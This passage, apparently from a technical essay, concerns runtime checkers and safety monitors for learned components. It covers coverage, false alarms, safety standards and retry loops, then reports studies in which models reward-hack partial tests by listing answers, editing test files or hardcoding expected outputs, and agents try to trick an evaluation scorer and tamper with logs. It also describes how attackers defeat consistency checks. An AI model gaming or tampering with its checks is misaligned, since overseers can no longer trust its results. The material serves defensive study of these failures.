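| 99% | 20 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 11 | 1 |
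| 100% | 10 | 0 |

At 90% coverage, proving the checker perfect would prevent only nine more failures per million demands, while raising coverage to 99% would prevent 89. Better proofs become as valuable as better coverage only when the uncovered share is about as small as pB. For most learned components, engineers should therefore spend their time finding better properties to check.

Coverage is also hard to measure. If all of 100 recorded dangerous failures violate a checked property, engineers can be 95% confident only that coverage is above 97%. Showing that it is above 99% takes about 300 such failures, and a component that fails once in 1,000 demands would take about 300,000 demands to produce them. *CUBICS* (2026) points out that runtime monitors typically report whether something violates a constraint, without estimating the probability of failure.

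A checker can test the wrong property, as happened on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two of its four engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, though other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used whichever one appeared healthier. That computer sent correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its alarms unless both control computers had failed.

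Littlewood and Rushby suggest checking how the fuel is distributed among the tanks instead. This check would have raised an alarm much earlier in the flight, probably without many false alarms. They recommend taking such properties from the safety case, the documented argument that the whole system is safe. The requirements for individual programs are a poorer source, because critical software usually meets them even when the system is in danger.

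### When most interventions are needless

A checker can also act when nothing is wrong. Littlewood and Rushby calculate the risk from a monitored system by adding two products:

risk per hour = cost of a missed failure × rate of missed failures + cost of a false alarm × rate of false alarms

A checker can miss a failure only when a dangerous situation arises, but it can raise a false alarm at any time. Littlewood and Rushby therefore want much stronger evidence against false alarms when these have serious consequences. Their example is a one-in-a-million probability that the checker has a fault that causes them. About one in 1,000 is enough if testing shows that even a faulty checker would rarely raise a false alarm.

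But a monitor without faults can still raise false alarms if it tests the wrong property. In May 1997, a monitor on American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as a sign that the aircraft's data network had failed. The aircraft actually was rolling that fast while the pilots were trying to recover from a series of stalls. The monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank for a while during the recovery.

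Even rare false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose a car needs its checker to intervene once in 100,000 hours, and the checker raises a false alarm once in 1,000 hours. Over 100,000 hours, it will raise about 100 false alarms and one real one, so about 100 of its 101 interventions will be needless. If the checker runs ten times a second, it is already raising only one false alarm in 36 million checks. To make half its interventions necessary, engineers would have to reduce that rate to one in 3.6 billion.

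A fleet of 1,000 taxis that each drive ten hours a day would make about ten needless emergency stops a day and one necessary stop every ten days. If one needless stop in 50 leads to a rear-end collision, the checker causes two collisions for every one it could prevent. If only one in 1,000 does, the checker prevents ten times as many collisions as it causes. This comparison assumes the collisions are equally serious.

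Passengers and operators mostly experience the needless stops, so they may learn to ignore the checker or switch it off, as F-16 pilots did with early ground-collision warnings. If operators keep a checker with 90% coverage switched off a fifth of the time, its effective coverage falls to 72%, and failures rise from 109 to 287 per million demands.

A less sensitive checker may then be safer. If engineers could cut false alarms to a tenth by accepting 80% coverage, and operators then left the checker on, there would be 208 failures per million demands. Ten of 11 interventions would still be unnecessary. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) sets a similar goal for perception monitors, which is to make a system safer without making it less available.

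The learned component can also avoid false alarms by staying well away from the checker's limits. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a self-driving car may have to give up a safe, efficient manoeuvre because it would set off the emergency brakes. This caution makes the car slower or less comfortable even when the checker never acts.

### What standards give credit for

Safety standards already let engineers develop a complex part less rigorously if a well-developed checker protects against the part's failures. Most of these standards specify levels of rigour instead of probabilities.

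ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades safety requirements from A to D, with D the strictest. Below A comes QM, which calls only for ordinary quality management. Engineers can split a D requirement between two sufficiently independent parts in three ways:

- C for one part and A for the other
- B for both parts
- D for one part and QM for the other

The D and QM split suits a learned component with a checker. The checker must meet the whole requirement at level D, and the safety argument doesn't rely on the learned component. A checker that covers only 90% of dangerous failures doesn't meet the requirement, however carefully engineers have verified its code. Giving both parts level B is harder to justify for two complex programs because it assumes they fail independently, as multiplying their failure rates does.

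Aircraft guidelines contain a similar rule. According to Littlewood and Rushby, engineers can build a system at Level A, the strictest level, from a Level C main channel and a Level A monitor. They see their formula as a mathematical basis for such rules, but warn that false alarms need a separate assessment.

Guidance for AI is newer and less settled. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) describes, among other arrangements, conventional safety functions that protect equipment controlled by AI. It is a technical report, so it sets no binding requirements. A more detailed specification is being developed, and the comment period for its part on examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, Part 3, closed in April 2026.

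The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and published a further draft of its guidance in June 2026. Qualification is the formal process of showing that people can rely on a tool. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that an AI tool aviation organisations use in their work may not need qualification if something else fully and independently verifies its outputs. Otherwise, the rigour of qualification should match the risk. "Fully" means 100% coverage in the formula above, and "independently" rules out shared faults, so few checks on learned components would earn this exemption.

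## Training or attacks that work against the checker

The calculations in the previous section assume that the mix of failures is the same in service as in testing. Suppose a test set contains 900 gross errors and 100 subtle ones. The checker catches all the gross errors and misses 20 of the subtle ones, so its miss rate is 2%. If engineers then retrain the learned component and it stops making gross errors, the same checker's miss rate rises to 20%.

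### Retrying until something passes

When a checker rejects a language model's answer, developers often have the model try again. Knight's retry block works the same way, but he assumed a perfect acceptance test in his formula.

Let e be the share of attempts that are wrong, and m the share of wrong attempts that the checker misses. Assume that it accepts every right answer. An attempt is then wrong and accepted with probability em, and right and accepted with probability 1 − e. Among accepted answers, the wrong share is

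em / (em + 1 − e)

With m = 0.02, this gives:

| Wrong attempts (e) | Average attempts until one passes | Wrong share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2% |
| 90% | 8 | 15% |
| 99% | 34 | 66% |
| 99.9% | 48 | 95% |

The checker is equally good in every row. But when only one attempt in 100 is right, there are 99 wrong answers for each right one, and the checker accepts two of the wrong ones on average.

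Limiting the number of attempts reduces wrong answers, because the system can use a fallback when no attempt passes. With e = 0.99, the system outputs a wrong answer 2% of the time with a limit of one attempt, 17% with 10 and 63% with 100. A lower limit also reduces right answers, which the system outputs 1%, 9% and 32% of the time, respectively.

Most workloads mix easy and hard tasks, and retries go mainly to the hard ones. Suppose a model gets 90 easy tasks, on which 10% of its attempts are wrong, and 10 hard tasks, on which 99.9% are wrong. If the model attempts each task once, the checker accepts about 0.4 wrong answers on average across the 100 tasks. If the model retries each task until an answer passes, the checker accepts almost 10.

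Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in short programming tasks. They used each task's original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to identify the programs that were actually correct. Several weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however often they retried. When the harm from a wrong program that passed was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models examined.

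The miss rate also depends on which model wrote the answer. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that the same fixed tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model's mistakes are probably subtler. GPT-4o can still be the better choice because it makes fewer mistakes. But if engineers measured the miss rate on Vicuna-7B and then switched to a model like GPT-4o that is wrong 10% of the time, they would expect 0.2% of accepted programs to be wrong, but the true figure would be 3.3%.

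Repeating the check instead of the attempt has mixed results. Iyengar examined eight language models that judged answers to mathematics problems, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted as correct by at least six of them, so taking a majority of nine judgements hardly changed the results. The majority vote raised the share of right answers by up to 4.8 percentage points on a set of science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less.

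### A safer controller in a less safe car

Ordinary training can weaken a checker even if the training never uses the checker's results. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) saved five successive versions of a neural network as it learned to drive a simulated car. They paired each version with the same safety monitor, a conventional program that measured distances with its own lidar and could trigger emergency braking.

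Each version drove 2,400 test trips without the monitor. The researchers then replayed the trips and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds before each crash. In the tests with twice the usual number of vehicles, versions 2 and 5 compared as follows:

| | Version 2 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per kilometre without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Share of these crashes that the monitor prevented | 75% | 60% |
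| Crashes per kilometre with the monitor | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Version 5 crashed 26% less often than version 2 without the monitor, but 18% more often when both had it. The extra training removed about 0.21 crashes per kilometre that the monitor would have prevented anyway, and added about 0.03 that it couldn't prevent.

With the monitor, version 5 averaged 0.174 crashes per kilometre across all traffic conditions. If the monitor had prevented the same share of crashes as it did for version 2, the rate would have been 0.107.

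The simulated car was far worse than any real product, and the experiment followed only one training run. With the monitor, version 5 was also safer than version 1. Terrosi and colleagues therefore claim only that the effect can happen, and don't estimate how common it is. They conclude that engineers need to test the controller and monitor together after every change to the controller. Retraining invalidates the checker's measured coverage, though a proof about the checker's code still holds.

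### Training on the test

The effect can be much stronger when the checker's verdict is the training signal. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the program tests only a partial property, training also rewards wrong answers that have that property. For example, *TritonRL* (2025) describes models that were supposed to write their own programs for a graphics chip but passed the tests by calling ready-made library code.

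*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) compared a partial check with a stricter one. Its tasks describe a set of trains, some of which go east, and ask for a general rule such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The partial check only tests whether the rule sorts the given trains correctly, so a model can pass it by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of giving a general rule. The stricter check renames the trains before applying the rule, which makes a list of names fail while a general rule still works.

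Researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one on a partial check and the other on a stricter one. After about 250 steps, the first copy's score on the partial check kept rising while its score on the stricter check levelled off. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The copy trained on the stricter check never developed a gap, which is good evidence that training on the partial check caused it, at least in this model. The commercial model GPT-5 Nano gave answers that passed only the partial check in 368 of 1,000 tasks, and the larger GPT-5 did so in four.

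When a checker selects training examples, a new model can learn to cheat from the ones it wrongly accepts. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and its test in another, and allowed them to edit both. When eight models were trained directly on the test result, only two learned to pass by changing the test or the puzzle. The researchers then trained the other models on 15,599 example solutions from a stronger model before repeating the same training. Every example had passed the test, but about 1.2% had done so by cheating. Afterward, two of the models cheated in over 96% of the final evaluation tasks, while Llama 3.1 8B still almost never did.

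Larger programming tasks leave more room for a program to pass its tests without working properly. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 30 systems, ranging from a small file reader to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined those features. They passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate on the hidden tests was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. The largest gaps grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size, and giving the agents more steps didn't reliably close them.

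The researchers call the whole gap "reward hacking", which is too broad, because an agent can also fail the hidden tests through ordinary mistakes in combining features. Some cases were clearly reward hacking, though. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just stored the answers to the visible tests.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this ambiguity by changing tests to contradict the written instructions, so that any program that passed had to violate the instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of tasks based on repairs to real software, but only 2.9% of a set based on short programming problems. In tests of newer models in *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), nearly every model searched its environment for an existing solution, mostly on the hardest problems, even though there was none to find.

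A leaky test doesn't always do this much damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models for 400 steps on programming tasks, using either the three or so original tests per task or about 100 additional ones. For the main model, the weaker original tests lowered accuracy on new tasks by only 0.2 percentage points, and the analysis ruled out a loss of more than about 0.75 points. Wrong programs that passed did not become more common during training. A likely reason is that each mistake worked on only one task, whereas listing the trains or editing the test works on all of them. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

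### Controllers trained with a shield

If a shield overrides a controller's unsafe actions during training, the training data may never include their consequences. Suppose a robot's controller commands full speed towards a wall and the shield brakes instead. Unless training penalises the command, the controller gets the same score as if it had braked itself, so training does not favour braking.

*CBF-RL* (2025), a study of robot controllers, reports that controllers trained with only a filter did well while the filter was running but markedly worse without it. Adding a penalty for unsafe commands during training produced controllers that could reach their goals without the filter.

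In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), agents whose shield was gradually removed during training still broke safety rules, but much less often than agents that had never had a shield.

Researchers disagree about whether to keep the shield after training. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) says developers can discard it once training has found the best policy, but recommends keeping it when the policy has no safety guarantee of its own. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) says it is critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the controller learns to work with that filter.

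Keeping the shield is the safer choice. A shield with a valid proof protects the system however much the controller depends on it. But engineers can't count the controller as a second layer of protection unless they have tested it with the shield off. If the controller commands unsafe actions ten times as often as they assumed, a shield that misses a fixed fraction of those actions will let through ten times as many as they expected.

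### Deliberate attacks

Consistency checks, such as comparing a traffic sign's label with its outline or a camera's detections with a lidar's, work well against accidental errors because the two sources are seldom wrong together. But an attacker can deliberately look for an input that makes both wrong.

Suppose such a check misses 2% of accidental errors. Even if an attacker's attempts were no better than random errors, 100 independent attempts would have an 87% chance of including at least one that passes. An attacker with a copy of the system can make these attempts in private, then submit only a successful one to the real system. If the check involves no randomness, the same input will pass every time.

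Attackers can also target whatever the checker doesn't cover. LeanGuard, for example, checks only tool calls, and many attacks on the agent's replies still succeeded.

A learned component can find such weaknesses during training without an outside attacker. *Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent whose outputs came to confuse a language model inside the checker, which then accepted wrong results. Adding a check on the style of the output stopped this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents spent days trying to trick the program that scored a cybersecurity evaluation, and also tried to tamper with logs.

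### Making the checker harder to get around

The most reliable defence is a complete check. If m is zero, no accepted answer is wrong, no matter how many attempts fail. Stroebl and colleagues therefore exempt proof checkers from their limit on retrying, though a proof checker can't detect that someone has stated the wrong theorem.

With 20 trials, Freivalds' test accepts any given wrong matrix product less than once in a million times. This holds even if an attacker chose the product, as long as the checker draws its random vectors after receiving it. But an attacker with a million attempts would have about a 61% chance of getting a wrong product accepted, so the system should also limit attempts and treat repeated rejections as a warning.

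Where only partial checks exist, giving the checker its own inputs makes an attack harder. For example, tampering with the camera's input doesn't affect a checker that uses lidar. Separate inputs don't solve the problem of continued training, though. The monitor that Terrosi and colleagues tested had its own lidar, but the share of crashes it prevented still fell as training continued.

Hidden tests prevent a model from writing a program around known answers. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Letting the agents read but not edit the tests preserved more of their performance on these tasks. Read-only access worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests, but it didn't stop agents from writing programs that recognised particular test inputs.

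Hiding a test is less effective if its result is still used as the training signal, because training can find the test's weaknesses by trial and error. Varying the test, as in the renamed trains, removes the reward for memorising particular cases. Before training with a checker, developers can also look for wrong answers that it accepts, as *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes.

All of these measures require that the complex component cannot alter the checker, which is Sha's condition of protection. The models in *Countdown-Code* could cheat by rewriting the test only because they had access to its file. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes a safer arrangement for coding agents. The evaluators copy the agent's files before any hidden test enters its workspace, run the tests on the copy and then delete the copy.

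A model also needs an acceptable way to fail. When Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and report a faulty task to a person, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and OpenAI o3's fell from 49% to 12%. The option made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1.
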